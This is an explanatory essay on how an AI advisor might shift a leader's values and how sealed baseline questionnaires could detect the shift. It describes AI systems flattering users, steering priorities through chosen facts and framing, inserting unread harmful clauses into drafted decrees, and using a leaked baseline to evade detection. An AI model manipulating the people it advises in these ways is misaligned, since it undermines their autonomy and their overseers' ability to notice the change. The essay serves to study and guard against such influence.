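# Detecting value drift in a leader caused by an AI advisor

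## What is value drift in an advised leader?

Value drift is a lasting change in what a person wants or ranks as important. Changes in factual beliefs do not count, since they happen daily and a good advisor ought to cause them. The concern here is value drift in a leader, such as a president, a prime minister or the head of a large company, who repeatedly consults an AI system for information, options, judgements or drafts. This AI advisor may be a commercial chatbot on a phone or a system that a government built for itself. The leader is what economists call the principal, the person whose goals an advisor should further. The worry is that the AI advisor may change those goals.

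Value drift, as defined here, can be good or bad. Holding office changes people, sometimes for the better, and a minister may come to care about prisons after visiting one. Endorsed drift is value drift that the leader, once changed, approves of and would defend as their own. It causes most of the difficulty in detecting harmful drift, because the obvious way to check whether an advisor has changed a leader's values for the worse is to ask the leader, and one who endorses the change will say nothing is wrong.

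No known study has tracked the values of a real leader advised by AI. Research on how AI systems influence people relies on experiments with members of the public and records of consumer chatbot use. Outsiders' knowledge of leaders comes from news reports.

### Beliefs, values and decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and the chatbot Claude. It distinguishes three ways a conversation could impair someone's choices: by leaving them with inaccurate beliefs about reality, with value judgements that are not authentically their own, or with actions that do not match their values. The paper gives the example of a citizen deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The same example applies to a president.

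A hypothetical president, Moreau, wins office promising to preserve an old state forest, although a mining company offers good money for the land. After a year of consulting an AI advisor, she gives the forest up. In one version of the example, the advisor told her that disease had already killed most of the trees. She still values a living forest above mining revenue, but she now believes there is little living forest left to protect. The advisor did its job if the survey behind this claim is sound, and misled her if it is false. Either way, her values haven't changed, and a new survey showing that most of the trees are alive could lead her to protect the forest again.

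Now suppose the leader knows that the forest is healthy. For a year the advisor has answered her questions about land in terms of forgone revenue, and she now gives revenue more weight. A survey won't change her priorities back, because she already knows the forest's condition. This is value drift. If she also says that she has grown into the job, it is endorsed drift.

In the last version, her values don't change. She is short of time, so she asks the advisor to draft a decree on the forest and signs it without reading the annex, which leases the land to loggers at a token rent. The loggers cut down the forest and the treasury receives almost nothing, which suits neither the president who loved the forest nor the one who would have sold it for a good price. Reading the annex aloud to her would probably be enough to make her withdraw the decree.

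The cases would look much the same in a newspaper, but they differ in how Moreau would respond to a correction, so detecting drift requires holding the facts fixed and asking her again. Even that can mislead. If she says that revenue matters more now because a recession has begun, she may always have put jobs first in bad years and forests first in good ones. Sharma and colleagues treat values as deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, whereas preferences apply only in particular instances. On that view, a single reversed decision is weak evidence of drift, and a pattern of reversals across unrelated questions is much stronger evidence.

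They test whether a judgement is authentic, whereas identifying drift initially requires knowing only whether the leader's values have changed and whether the advisor changed them. A leader won over by open argument has drifted, even though the change may be authentic. They also state explicitly that deferring to someone else's judgement does not by itself disempower anyone. Heavy use of an AI advisor is therefore not proof of drift.

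### How an advisor can shift values

An advisor can shift a leader's values because a developer, a foreign intelligence service or an official who writes its instructions wants it to, but it can also do so without anyone intending it. Developers have long trained chatbots partly on human ratings, and Sharma and colleagues point out that such ratings can encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In their data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. Training on those ratings would reward the pattern even though nobody chose it. The researchers allow another interpretation, that people have a robust preference for deferring.

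An advisor's choice of facts is the least visible route to drift, since every fact may be true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of a chatbot told to supply confirming examples. Even a rational person can be misled this way. She updates by multiplying the odds of a view by how likely the new example is if the view is right, divided by how likely it is if the rival view is right. Suppose Moreau gives even odds to the idea that mines enrich poor districts, and treats each success story as twice as likely if the idea is true. Five stories take her to 32 to 1. But if the advisor picked the stories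 because they fitted her idea, she would have heard them whether or not it was true, so the ratio should be one and her odds should stay even.

The experiment concerns beliefs, and extending its findings to values is a plausible conjecture. A president who reads about mining revenue every morning and about forests twice a year may end up caring about them in roughly those proportions.

Framing acts earlier, by shaping what a decision is about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) is an argument about institutions, not an experiment. Its examples are hospitals, employers and welfare agencies where an AI system turns need into a predicted cost and merit into a score, which fixes the terms before anyone decides. The paper is mostly about people subject to such systems, but the point also applies to a ruler. If the advisor files the forest under "underused assets",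 Moreau can reject every proposal that follows and still end up thinking of the forest as an asset.

The menu of options an advisor presents is a closely related influence. Researchers use the term "choice architecture" for which alternatives appear, how many, and in what order, all of which shape what people choose. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) applies the idea to shopping advice. A shop has someone who decides what goes on the shelf, and a search engine has a ranking. A chatbot composes a short list when it is asked, with no fixed catalogue behind it, so there may be nobody who decided to leave an option out. If Moreau's advisor offers her three ways to lease the forest and never mentions paying the district to keep it, she may never consider it. After a year of choosing among leases, she may infer that she is the sort of president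 who favours leasing, though shopping studies cannot confirm that this happens.

Flattery, by contrast, starts from the leader's own leanings and hardens them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people, in which some participants recalled a personal conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side were less willing to repair the relationship. This result is closer to values than the number puzzle is, because it concerns what people were prepared to do for someone else, but one conversation cannot show a lasting change.

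Flattery does not necessarily push a person's decisions further in the direction they already leaned, because people can discount praise when they recognise it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures this effect as polarisation, the gap in average choices between people who first leaned one way and people who first leaned the other. The gap widens if flattery hardens those leanings. The measure needs two groups, so nobody can compute it for a single president.

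Finally, an AI advisor's drafting may shift a leader's views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people's posts leaned towards that side, and so did their attitudes in a survey afterwards. Drafting can also produce text that doesn't reflect the writer's own views, as with Moreau's decree. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) covers five studies in which 2,939 writers composed paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. The help distorted how readers saw the writers and their views. A leader's readers include ministers, allies and markets, who act on what they read. Some of the Claude users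 whom Sharma and colleagues studied regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". A president who has given an AI-drafted speech on television has more reason than they did to decide that it expressed her own views.

There is evidence against all this. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person, or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, and it did share more facts and justify its recommendations more often, but donations did not differ across the groups. So people may find an advisor convincing without changing their choices, at least over one conversation with real money at stake, and shifts in survey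 answers like those Jakesch and colleagues found need not carry over into conduct. None of these experiments tested months of advice to one person.

### Why leaders are a special case

These routes could work on anybody, but a leader has fewer people around her who can easily point out the change. If an ordinary user comes away from a chatbot with odd new priorities, friends and family can say so with little risk. A president has few peers, and the people who see her every day owe her their jobs, so remarking that she no longer cares about the things she used to care about means criticising their boss.

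Her preferences also become instructions. Once Moreau ranks revenue above forests, ministries rewrite their plans and she promotes officials who agree with her, until the people and documents around her all support the new ranking. Sharma and colleagues describe a milder version of this in private life, where someone who acts on inauthentic values ends up in circumstances that reflect them. A head of government can reshape a whole administration this way. Her choices bind millions of people who never spoke to the advisor and cannot opt out of its influence.

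Some features of office help protect leaders against value drift. Leaders have long public records, parties that hold them to a programme, and opponents whose job includes looking for inconsistency. This protection is weaker than it might be, because a leader can always dismiss an opponent's criticism as rivalry.

If an AI advisor changes what a leader wants, people can lose control of their government even while a human remains in charge. Having a human in charge is reassuring because the human's aims come from somewhere other than the machine. Once the advisor has shaped those aims, the leader may sign every order with conviction, but the orders might serve the aims of whoever wrote the advisor's instructions, or aims that training produced without anyone intending them. Sharma and colleagues connect their work to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues (2025) about gradual disempowerment,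 which holds that as AI systems outcompete people in the roles that keep an economy or a culture running, people lose the ability to keep the economy and culture in line with human values. With an advised leader, a similar loss of control could happen without AI taking over her role.

### Leaders who already consult chatbots

On 20 October 2026 the head of South Korea's new Serious Crime Investigation Agency attended a Cabinet meeting for the first time, and opposition politicians objected that this would undermine the agency's independence. The next day President Lee Jae Myung replied on X with a response from Google's chatbot Gemini. The Korea Times' *President Lee to increase engagement through live broadcasts, social media* (2026) reports that he cited it for the claim that barring the agency's chief and his counterpart at the Prosecution Service from Cabinet meetings would be unconstitutional.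 Opposition lawmaker Na Kyung-won then consulted Gemini herself and reported a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify their attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted. She may be right, but chatbots can also give different answers to identical questions, according to researchers quoted in The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

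Neither explanation would make this a case of drift. Footage in SBS's *제미나이에 물어봤다…중수청장 배석 불가론, 억지* shows Lee telling the Cabinet on 13 October, eight days before the post, that he would stay out of particular cases but that sharing the general direction of government was very important. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"* reports that he wrote on 22 October that he had quoted Gemini to show how poor the critics' argument was, not because he lacked the answer. His press secretary called the decision the president's own philosophy and will. A leader's office would issue such statements whether or not they were true, so the earlier footage is stronger evidence. But Lee said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, so footage from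 eight days before the post can't show what his views were before any AI advice.

In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI tools quite often. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes him in English as saying, "If for nothing else than for a second opinion." He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite, which is a sensible question because AI systems tend to agree with their users. His spokesman said that he used AI only for general analysis and first assessments and shared no security-sensitive information, Euronews reported. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that relying on AI for simple things breeds overconfidence in it. Her objection is a prediction, and the reports don't compare what Kristersson wanted before and after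 he started using AI, so neither can show drift. The public knows even less about other leaders' use of AI. Donald Trump, for example, told reporters that he uses it but declined to say how.

Four kinds of method could supply the missing comparison. Leaders or their staff can record a baseline, meaning the leader's preferences before, or outside, the advisor's influence, and ask the same questions again later. Analysts can compare advised decisions with unadvised ones to estimate the unadvised counterfactual, which is what the leader would have decided, or come to want, without the advisor. Auditors can search for steering in the interaction log, which records what the leader asked, what the advisor answered, and the advisor's version and instructions at the time. A confidant, someone who knows the leader well and can tell them unwelcome things, may notice that the leader's priorities have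 changed.

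## Would a leader notice the change?

If Moreau could reliably notice drift in her own values, she would have little need for these methods, because she could compare what she wants now with what she wanted when she took office and decide whether she liked the difference. Researchers have tested this ability only in members of the public, mostly in sessions lasting minutes. Some of them measured both how much an AI system influenced people and what those people understood about that influence. Participants often sensed that the AI system had influenced them, but they were worse at judging how much and at saying what they would have thought without it.

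### Advice fitted to the person

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot, and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers picked them so that any order was defensible. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. For half the participants, it also tied its arguments to their lives, including their job, age, income and personal values. This tailoring changed neither the evidence nor the ranking it defended.

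Of the participants who heard arguments with this tailoring, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who heard untailored ones. The tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking. Yet it made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the chatbot, including how right its ranking seemed, how much participants trusted it and whether they would use it again. The study could have missed small differences, and the result for likeability was inconclusive. Still, if a leader's office asked her every month whether she was happy with her advisor, she might give the same answer each time while the advice was changing her decisions.

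Participants noticed the chatbot's influence but changed their rankings anyway. On a seven-point scale, those who heard tailored arguments rated its influence on their decision at 5.20, against 4.46 for the others. People who began furthest from the chatbot's ranking also moved furthest towards it, largely because they had more room to move, even though they thought its ranking was less correct than other participants did.

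This experiment measured choices between shares and used values only as material for the chatbot's arguments. An advisor could use a leader's values in the same way, because after talking to her for a year it knows what she cares about. If Moreau cares about village schools, the advisor can present the mine as a way to pay for them. She would then see giving up the forest as loyalty to her own values, and she might be right. It would be drift only if she later ranked forests lower in decisions that had nothing to do with schools.

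### How much of the change lasts

A single conversation can shift people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and, in another experiment, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

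The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages as short and slow as a human's, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A leader's advisor has no such limit and normally produces long briefings. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

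The same researchers also tested behaviour. An AI system instructed to raise money for Save the Children got participants to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. But Maier and colleagues found no difference in donations after a talk with a chatbot. The AI system's instructions may partly explain why the results differ.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. On a new decision about donating, about four and a half months later, neither the AI system's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. This is the best evidence that an isolated conversation won't permanently change what a leader wants. But a leader may consult her advisor every day, and the experiments didn't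 test whether the effects of repeated conversations build up faster than they fade.

A study of daily use comes closer to the leader's situation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Over the month, the share who said they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. In a separate question, the share who said they would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

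Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while it barely changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused the difference. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the results cover only those who kept to the daily routine and completed the surveys. They measure participants' stated preferences, not whom they later talked to, and don't show whether participants noticed that their preferences had changed.

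Even so, this is a change in what people want after weeks of ordinary conversation, which few other experiments show. Such a change would also make drift harder to notice, because a leader who prefers to confide in her AI advisor sees less of the people who might spot it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a shift in the same direction among people using chatbots that agree with them, compared with people using neutral ones.

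*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgments, which are closer to moral principles than shares or the choice of a listener. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one act, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, a familiar temptation for leaders. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above the midpoint, and for strictness if below it. Where it urged leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Where it urged strictness, as it did with 26 participants, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not shift.

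The sample is small, and some of the movement could be chance, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also asked how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment, and those answers moved much less consistently. Sharma and colleagues describe values as principles that guide a person across many situations. By that definition, a new rating for one act, with little change in the punishment, is weak evidence that a value has changed.

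Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation because they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That inference is shaky because investors in Rahman and colleagues' experiment also rated their chatbot about the same with or without tailored arguments, yet reported feeling more influenced when the arguments were tailored.

Repetition can strengthen influence within a single session too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and saw a biased AI system's answer each time. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials where the system disagreed, and working with it increased their bias. Judging faces is very different from weighing jobs against forests, but the result suggests that the effects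 of small disagreements can accumulate.

Researchers set up most of these chatbots to push people in a chosen direction. A leader's advisor may not be set up that way, and it would then probably influence her more slowly than the experiments imply, and perhaps not in a consistent direction. A short experiment can show that such influence is possible, but not how quickly a president would change over a year of advice.

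### What people think moved them

The most direct test of awareness is to ask people what they would have decided without the advice. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) did this with the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Two weeks after its release, ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers and then gave a judgement, and the judgements followed the advice. In the version where saving the five means pushing a stranger off a bridge, the advice flipped the majority view.

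Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Many of them may have been right, but the judgements that people said they would have made alone still followed the advice, mostly about as closely as their real ones did. If everyone had correctly accounted for the advice's influence, those imagined judgements should have been similar whichever advice people had read. Only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same without advice. As planned beforehand, the researchers analysed only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the people who misjudged its influence had been paying attention.

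The researchers could see the error only by comparing groups, because no single participant's answer was visibly wrong. Likewise, a president's claim that she would have reached the same decision alone could be mistaken without looking wrong.

Later studies have narrowed the finding. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the advice influenced people whether or not it came with reasons, which suggests that the difficulty of the dilemma matters more than the quality of the argument. A leader who remembers her advisor convincing her may therefore be wrong about why she changed her mind. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people in total and found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. However, decisions based on negative emotions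 were resistant to it, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

Jakesch and colleagues showed in 2023 that an opinionated writing assistant could shift its users' attitudes as well as their text. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed up with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias in its suggestions. These are opinions on policy, though opinions on the death penalty surely draw on values as well as facts.

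Noticing an AI advisor's bias may not protect a leader much. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which. Those who recognised the bias were swayed as much as those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less.

### Flattery and warnings

Flattery is especially hard to notice because it confirms what people already think, and they like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the study of personal conflicts, also found that participants trusted and preferred the chatbot that took their side. These results give a leader little reason to expect that she would feel uncomfortable enough to notice flattery.

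*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings protect people from a flattering chatbot. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with the chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation, and the more explicit banners carried a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The explicit banners lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not reliably make participants less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship, though the estimates don't rule out a small reduction in how sure they were.

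Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The gap between the 80% and the 67% in the trolley experiment fits that explanation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people can discount praise they recognise. This is compatible with the explanation, because a general notice about a chatbot is different from spotting flattery in a particular reply.

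A leader may also have nothing to compare her advisor with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a default assistant with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for a version told to put accuracy first and 89.5% for a strongly flattering one. Users' responses to the default and flattering versions did not differ significantly on the measures the study compared. Someone who has only used the default version will think its level of agreement is normal.

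People who notice a change may not object to it, either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers came across as more opinionated, competent and positive when they used AI. They disliked many of these distortions once they learned of them, but still preferred the AI-assisted text. Moreau might read that her speeches have hardened since she began using an advisor, agree that they have, and keep the speeches.

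### Are leaders harder to influence?

Nearly all of these participants were volunteers earning small sums in online studies, and someone paid a few dollars to rank shares has little reason to resist a chatbot. Leaders' values might be better protected because they have spent years defending positions in public, they deal with lobbyists every week, and a mistake can end their careers.

Some evidence favours this objection. Among the investors in Rahman and colleagues' study, 38.6% of those who called themselves advanced or expert changed their ranking, compared with 52.0% of the less experienced. The experienced investors also reported feeling less influenced. However, the difference in rankings was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and more than a third of the experienced group still changed their ranking. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems' lead over human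 persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew the issue better and 7.0 points among those who knew it less well. Ikeda found that people with a stronger fear of being wrong were more open to advice, and politicians may have less of that fear than most.

Knowledge therefore gives leaders modest protection, and only on subjects they know. A finance minister who becomes president still has to decide about forests, vaccines and fighter jets. Experience can also make a person more trusting, since the experienced investors judged the chatbot more ethical and sincere than the novices did. In the study of personal conflicts, none of the personal traits tested significantly changed how flattery affected users' views of the chatbot.

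A leader's confidence that she can resist influence is weak evidence that she can. In the trolley experiment, 79% of participants considered themselves more ethical than the others, which can't be true of all of them. A leader's long practice at rejecting arguments protects her mainly against arguments she disagrees with, and a flattering advisor gives her arguments she agrees with. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they persuaded, and that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. An advisor that a leader has relied on for a year is no longer a stranger. The case that leaders are immune and the case that they are vulnerable both rest on extrapolation, but the experiments give more support to the view that leaders would resist somewhat better than the public than to the view that they would be safe.

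### Why memory hides drift

To notice drift, a leader has to remember what she used to want, but people who change their minds tend to recall their old opinion as closer to the new one than it was. People can also miss changes to their choices, which psychologists call choice blindness. When an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, many people don't notice and go on to give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected. The same effect occurs with answers on political questionnaires. None of this research involved AI advisors.

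Public office might make the change harder to notice. Moreau has to justify her decisions, often within hours and on camera. Once she has explained several times why revenue comes first, she has sincere reasons for the new ranking that come to mind more easily than her earlier views. Drift over a year would also happen in steps too small to tell apart from ordinary changes of mood. Both points are conjectures, though they fit what the experiments found.

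Two of those experiments suggest that people may be more likely to notice an advisor's influence when they can see their original answer. The participants in the trolley experiment read the advice before they gave any judgement, so they had no earlier answer to compare, and most of them thought that the advice had made no difference. Rahman and colleagues asked for a ranking first and kept it on the screen beside the chatbot's ranking during the conversation. Their participants could see how much their ranking had changed, and on average they reported that the chatbot had influenced them. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and seeing the first answer did not stop people from changing it. But it gave them a more reliable check than memory, which a president seldom has for the questions she puts to her advisor.

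## What can a recorded baseline show?

A baseline lets a leader compare the answers she gave before the advisor arrived with her later answers to the same questions, which she can't do from memory. No head of government appears to have made one for this purpose. The evidence on how well it would work comes from online volunteers who judged hypothetical cases several times over days or weeks, and from a mathematical model. The figures for President Moreau are invented.

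### What to write down

Moreau's baseline could begin with paired choices of the kind she will face in office. One pair might be a healthy old forest or a mining lease on the same land that would pay for two hospitals. The facts are given in the question, so a later change in her beliefs about the forest shouldn't alter her answer. Other pairs would weigh pensions against debt or police powers against privacy, with the amounts varied to find roughly where her choice changes.

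Most of the pairs should be hard for her. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that difficult choices reveal the most about how a person decides, because they lie close to the point where one consideration starts to outweigh another. A small change in Moreau's priorities would change those answers first. But people also answer hard questions least consistently, so she needs some easy ones too, including some about things she would never do, such as postponing an election or using the tax office against opponents. She should answer those the same way every time, so even one change would be worth discussing.

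Moreau's choices alone don't show why she made them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tracked hundreds of people's moral choices in *Moral Change or Noise?* but could not tell from the choices why any individual had changed. They recommend collecting reasons as well. Moreau could explain a few dozen of her answers, either in handwriting or to a human note-taker, because a writing assistant might supply reasons of its own.

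The reasons also help separate values from tactics. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. Moreau might refuse a lease because a by-election is coming, or because she thinks a country should not sell what it cannot replace. If she drops the first reason after the by-election, her values haven't drifted.

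She should also write down what evidence would change her mind. She might say that she would lease the forest if unemployment in the district passed 15%, or if an independent survey found most of the trees dead. Without such a note, almost any later event could serve as an excuse for a new view.

Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study made 60 choices in about 22 minutes. At that rate, 200 choices would take a little over an hour, or somewhat more if the questions are wordier. Repeating the exercise may be harder, since only 404 of the study's 1,410 participants gave valid answers in three or more sessions.

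Politicians answer standard questionnaires when they see a reason to. *Keeping Promises* (Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz, 2014) reports that 85% of some 3,500 candidates in Switzerland in 2011 filled in the questionnaire on smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Some Swiss parties gave their candidates guidelines for answering. In a survey of candidates, 10% said they had followed the guidelines to a considerable extent, and another 45% said they had on a few questions. Analysts can also rebuild a baseline from speeches and votes, but a leader has less reason to pose in a private questionnaire, because no voter will read it.

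### Why the advisor must not see it

A baseline needs a date nobody can dispute, because its value depends on being recorded before the advice. South Korea's president said he relied on ChatGPT before he took office, so answers he recorded on his first day would already have reflected any influence it had on him. A leader in that position can still record a baseline and note which AI tools she has used and for how long, but the baseline will only reveal drift from that day on.

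The seal also protects the record from the leader. Without it, she might correct an answer that has become embarrassing, or reread her old answers before a retest and repeat them for consistency. She should see them after the retest, when she can learn from the comparison. A court registry or a national auditor could hold a paper copy and publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that anyone with the file can recompute. Changing even one word of the file would change the hash.

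The strongest reason for secrecy is that anyone who wanted to steer Moreau through the advisor could use the baseline to avoid the 200 tested questions and try to change her views on others. Her list of evidence that would change her mind would also help them persuade her. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot persuaded more investors when it tied its arguments to their lives and personal values, and a baseline would contain a president's values in her own words.

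An advisor could also make the baseline unreliable even if nobody is using it to steer the leader. If it can search her files, it may use her old answers to predict what she wants and repeat them back to her. Her retest would then show a stability that the advisor had helped to produce. So the advisor should have no part in writing the questions, asking them or scoring the answers, and she should not discuss the questions or her answers with it.

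### How much people change anyway

People's answers to the same question vary from day to day even when no one is influencing them. A recorded baseline can reveal drift only if a leader's answers have changed more than this normal variation would explain.

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to the same question about who should get a kidney transplant. They asked volunteers to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, with 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six questions in every session, reordering the patients and their details so that people would not recognise them. They ran the study twice, analysing 19 people the first time and 52 the second. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on questions where almost everyone agreed, but changed their answer around 10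 to 18% of the time on controversial ones.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. In the larger study, people spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice, for instance 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question. A pop-up window let them go back before confirming, but they did so in fewer than 2% of cases. The best predictor of wavering was a small gap between the two patients' scores, which the researchers calculated from their estimates of how much weight each person gave to each detail. People also differed a great deal. Some never changed an answer to a controversial question, and others chose each patient about half the time.

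Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. They described each patient by eight details, such as years on the waiting list and number of child dependents, and asked six of the questions twice in every session. Their first measure, response stability, is how often a person gave their most common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%. On average, people departed from their most common answer about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs.

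Their second measure, model stability, concerns a person's way of deciding across all the questions. For each session, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the person's 60 choices, which estimated how much each detail counted. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the predictions matched. Two unrelated models would match on many pairs by luck, so they corrected for that:

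model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the person's choices in both sessions led to identical predictions. Scores fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), even though the whole study lasted only days.

Model stability suits a leader better in principle, because value drift should appear as a pattern across many questions, but 60 answers are too few to measure it well. Boerstler and colleagues used a similar method and found that models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. They also invented a participant who always applied one fixed rule, and even that participant's models agreed only 88% of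 the time. A method that can barely distinguish one person from another would be very unlikely to detect a small shift in a president's priorities.

Some ordinary change looks like drift. Many of the steadier participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied more, over successive sessions, on the factor that mattered most to them. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been tired, or that their preferences may have been settling as they practised. If Moreau gives revenue more weight at her second sitting, fatigue or practice could explain the change without any influence from the advisor.

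These published rates can't serve directly as a leader's noise floor because they count departures from a person's usual answer, whereas a baseline compares one sitting with another. Suppose Moreau departs from her usual answer 10% of the time on every question. Two sittings differ whenever she departs in one and not in the other, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If instead she never wavers on four-fifths of the questions and is equally likely to give either answer on the rest, her average departure rate is still 10%, but two sittings differ on only 10% of the questions. By the same arithmetic, Keswani and colleagues' range of 6 to 20% is compatible with anything from 6 to 32% of answers changing between two sittings. Moreau can therefore safely use only her own noise floor, which she has to measure before the advisor arrives.

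### A worked example

Moreau answers 200 paired choices shortly before her office installs the advisor. Two weeks later, with the advisor still not installed, she answers them again, and 24 answers (12%) differ from the first set. After a year of daily advice, she answers them a third time, and 44 (22%) differ from the first set.

A standard test divides the gap between the two rates by the amount that such a gap typically varies by chance. The result is called z:

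z = (0.22 − 0.12) ÷ √(2 × 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.7

Here 0.17 is the average of the two rates and 0.83 is the remainder. Chance would produce a gap at least this wide less than one time in a hundred, so something other than the wavering seen in the first two weeks has probably changed her answers. If she had answered only 40 questions and changed her mind at the same rates, z would be about 1.2. Chance would then produce a gap at least this wide nearly one time in four, and her office would have no good reason to suspect anything.

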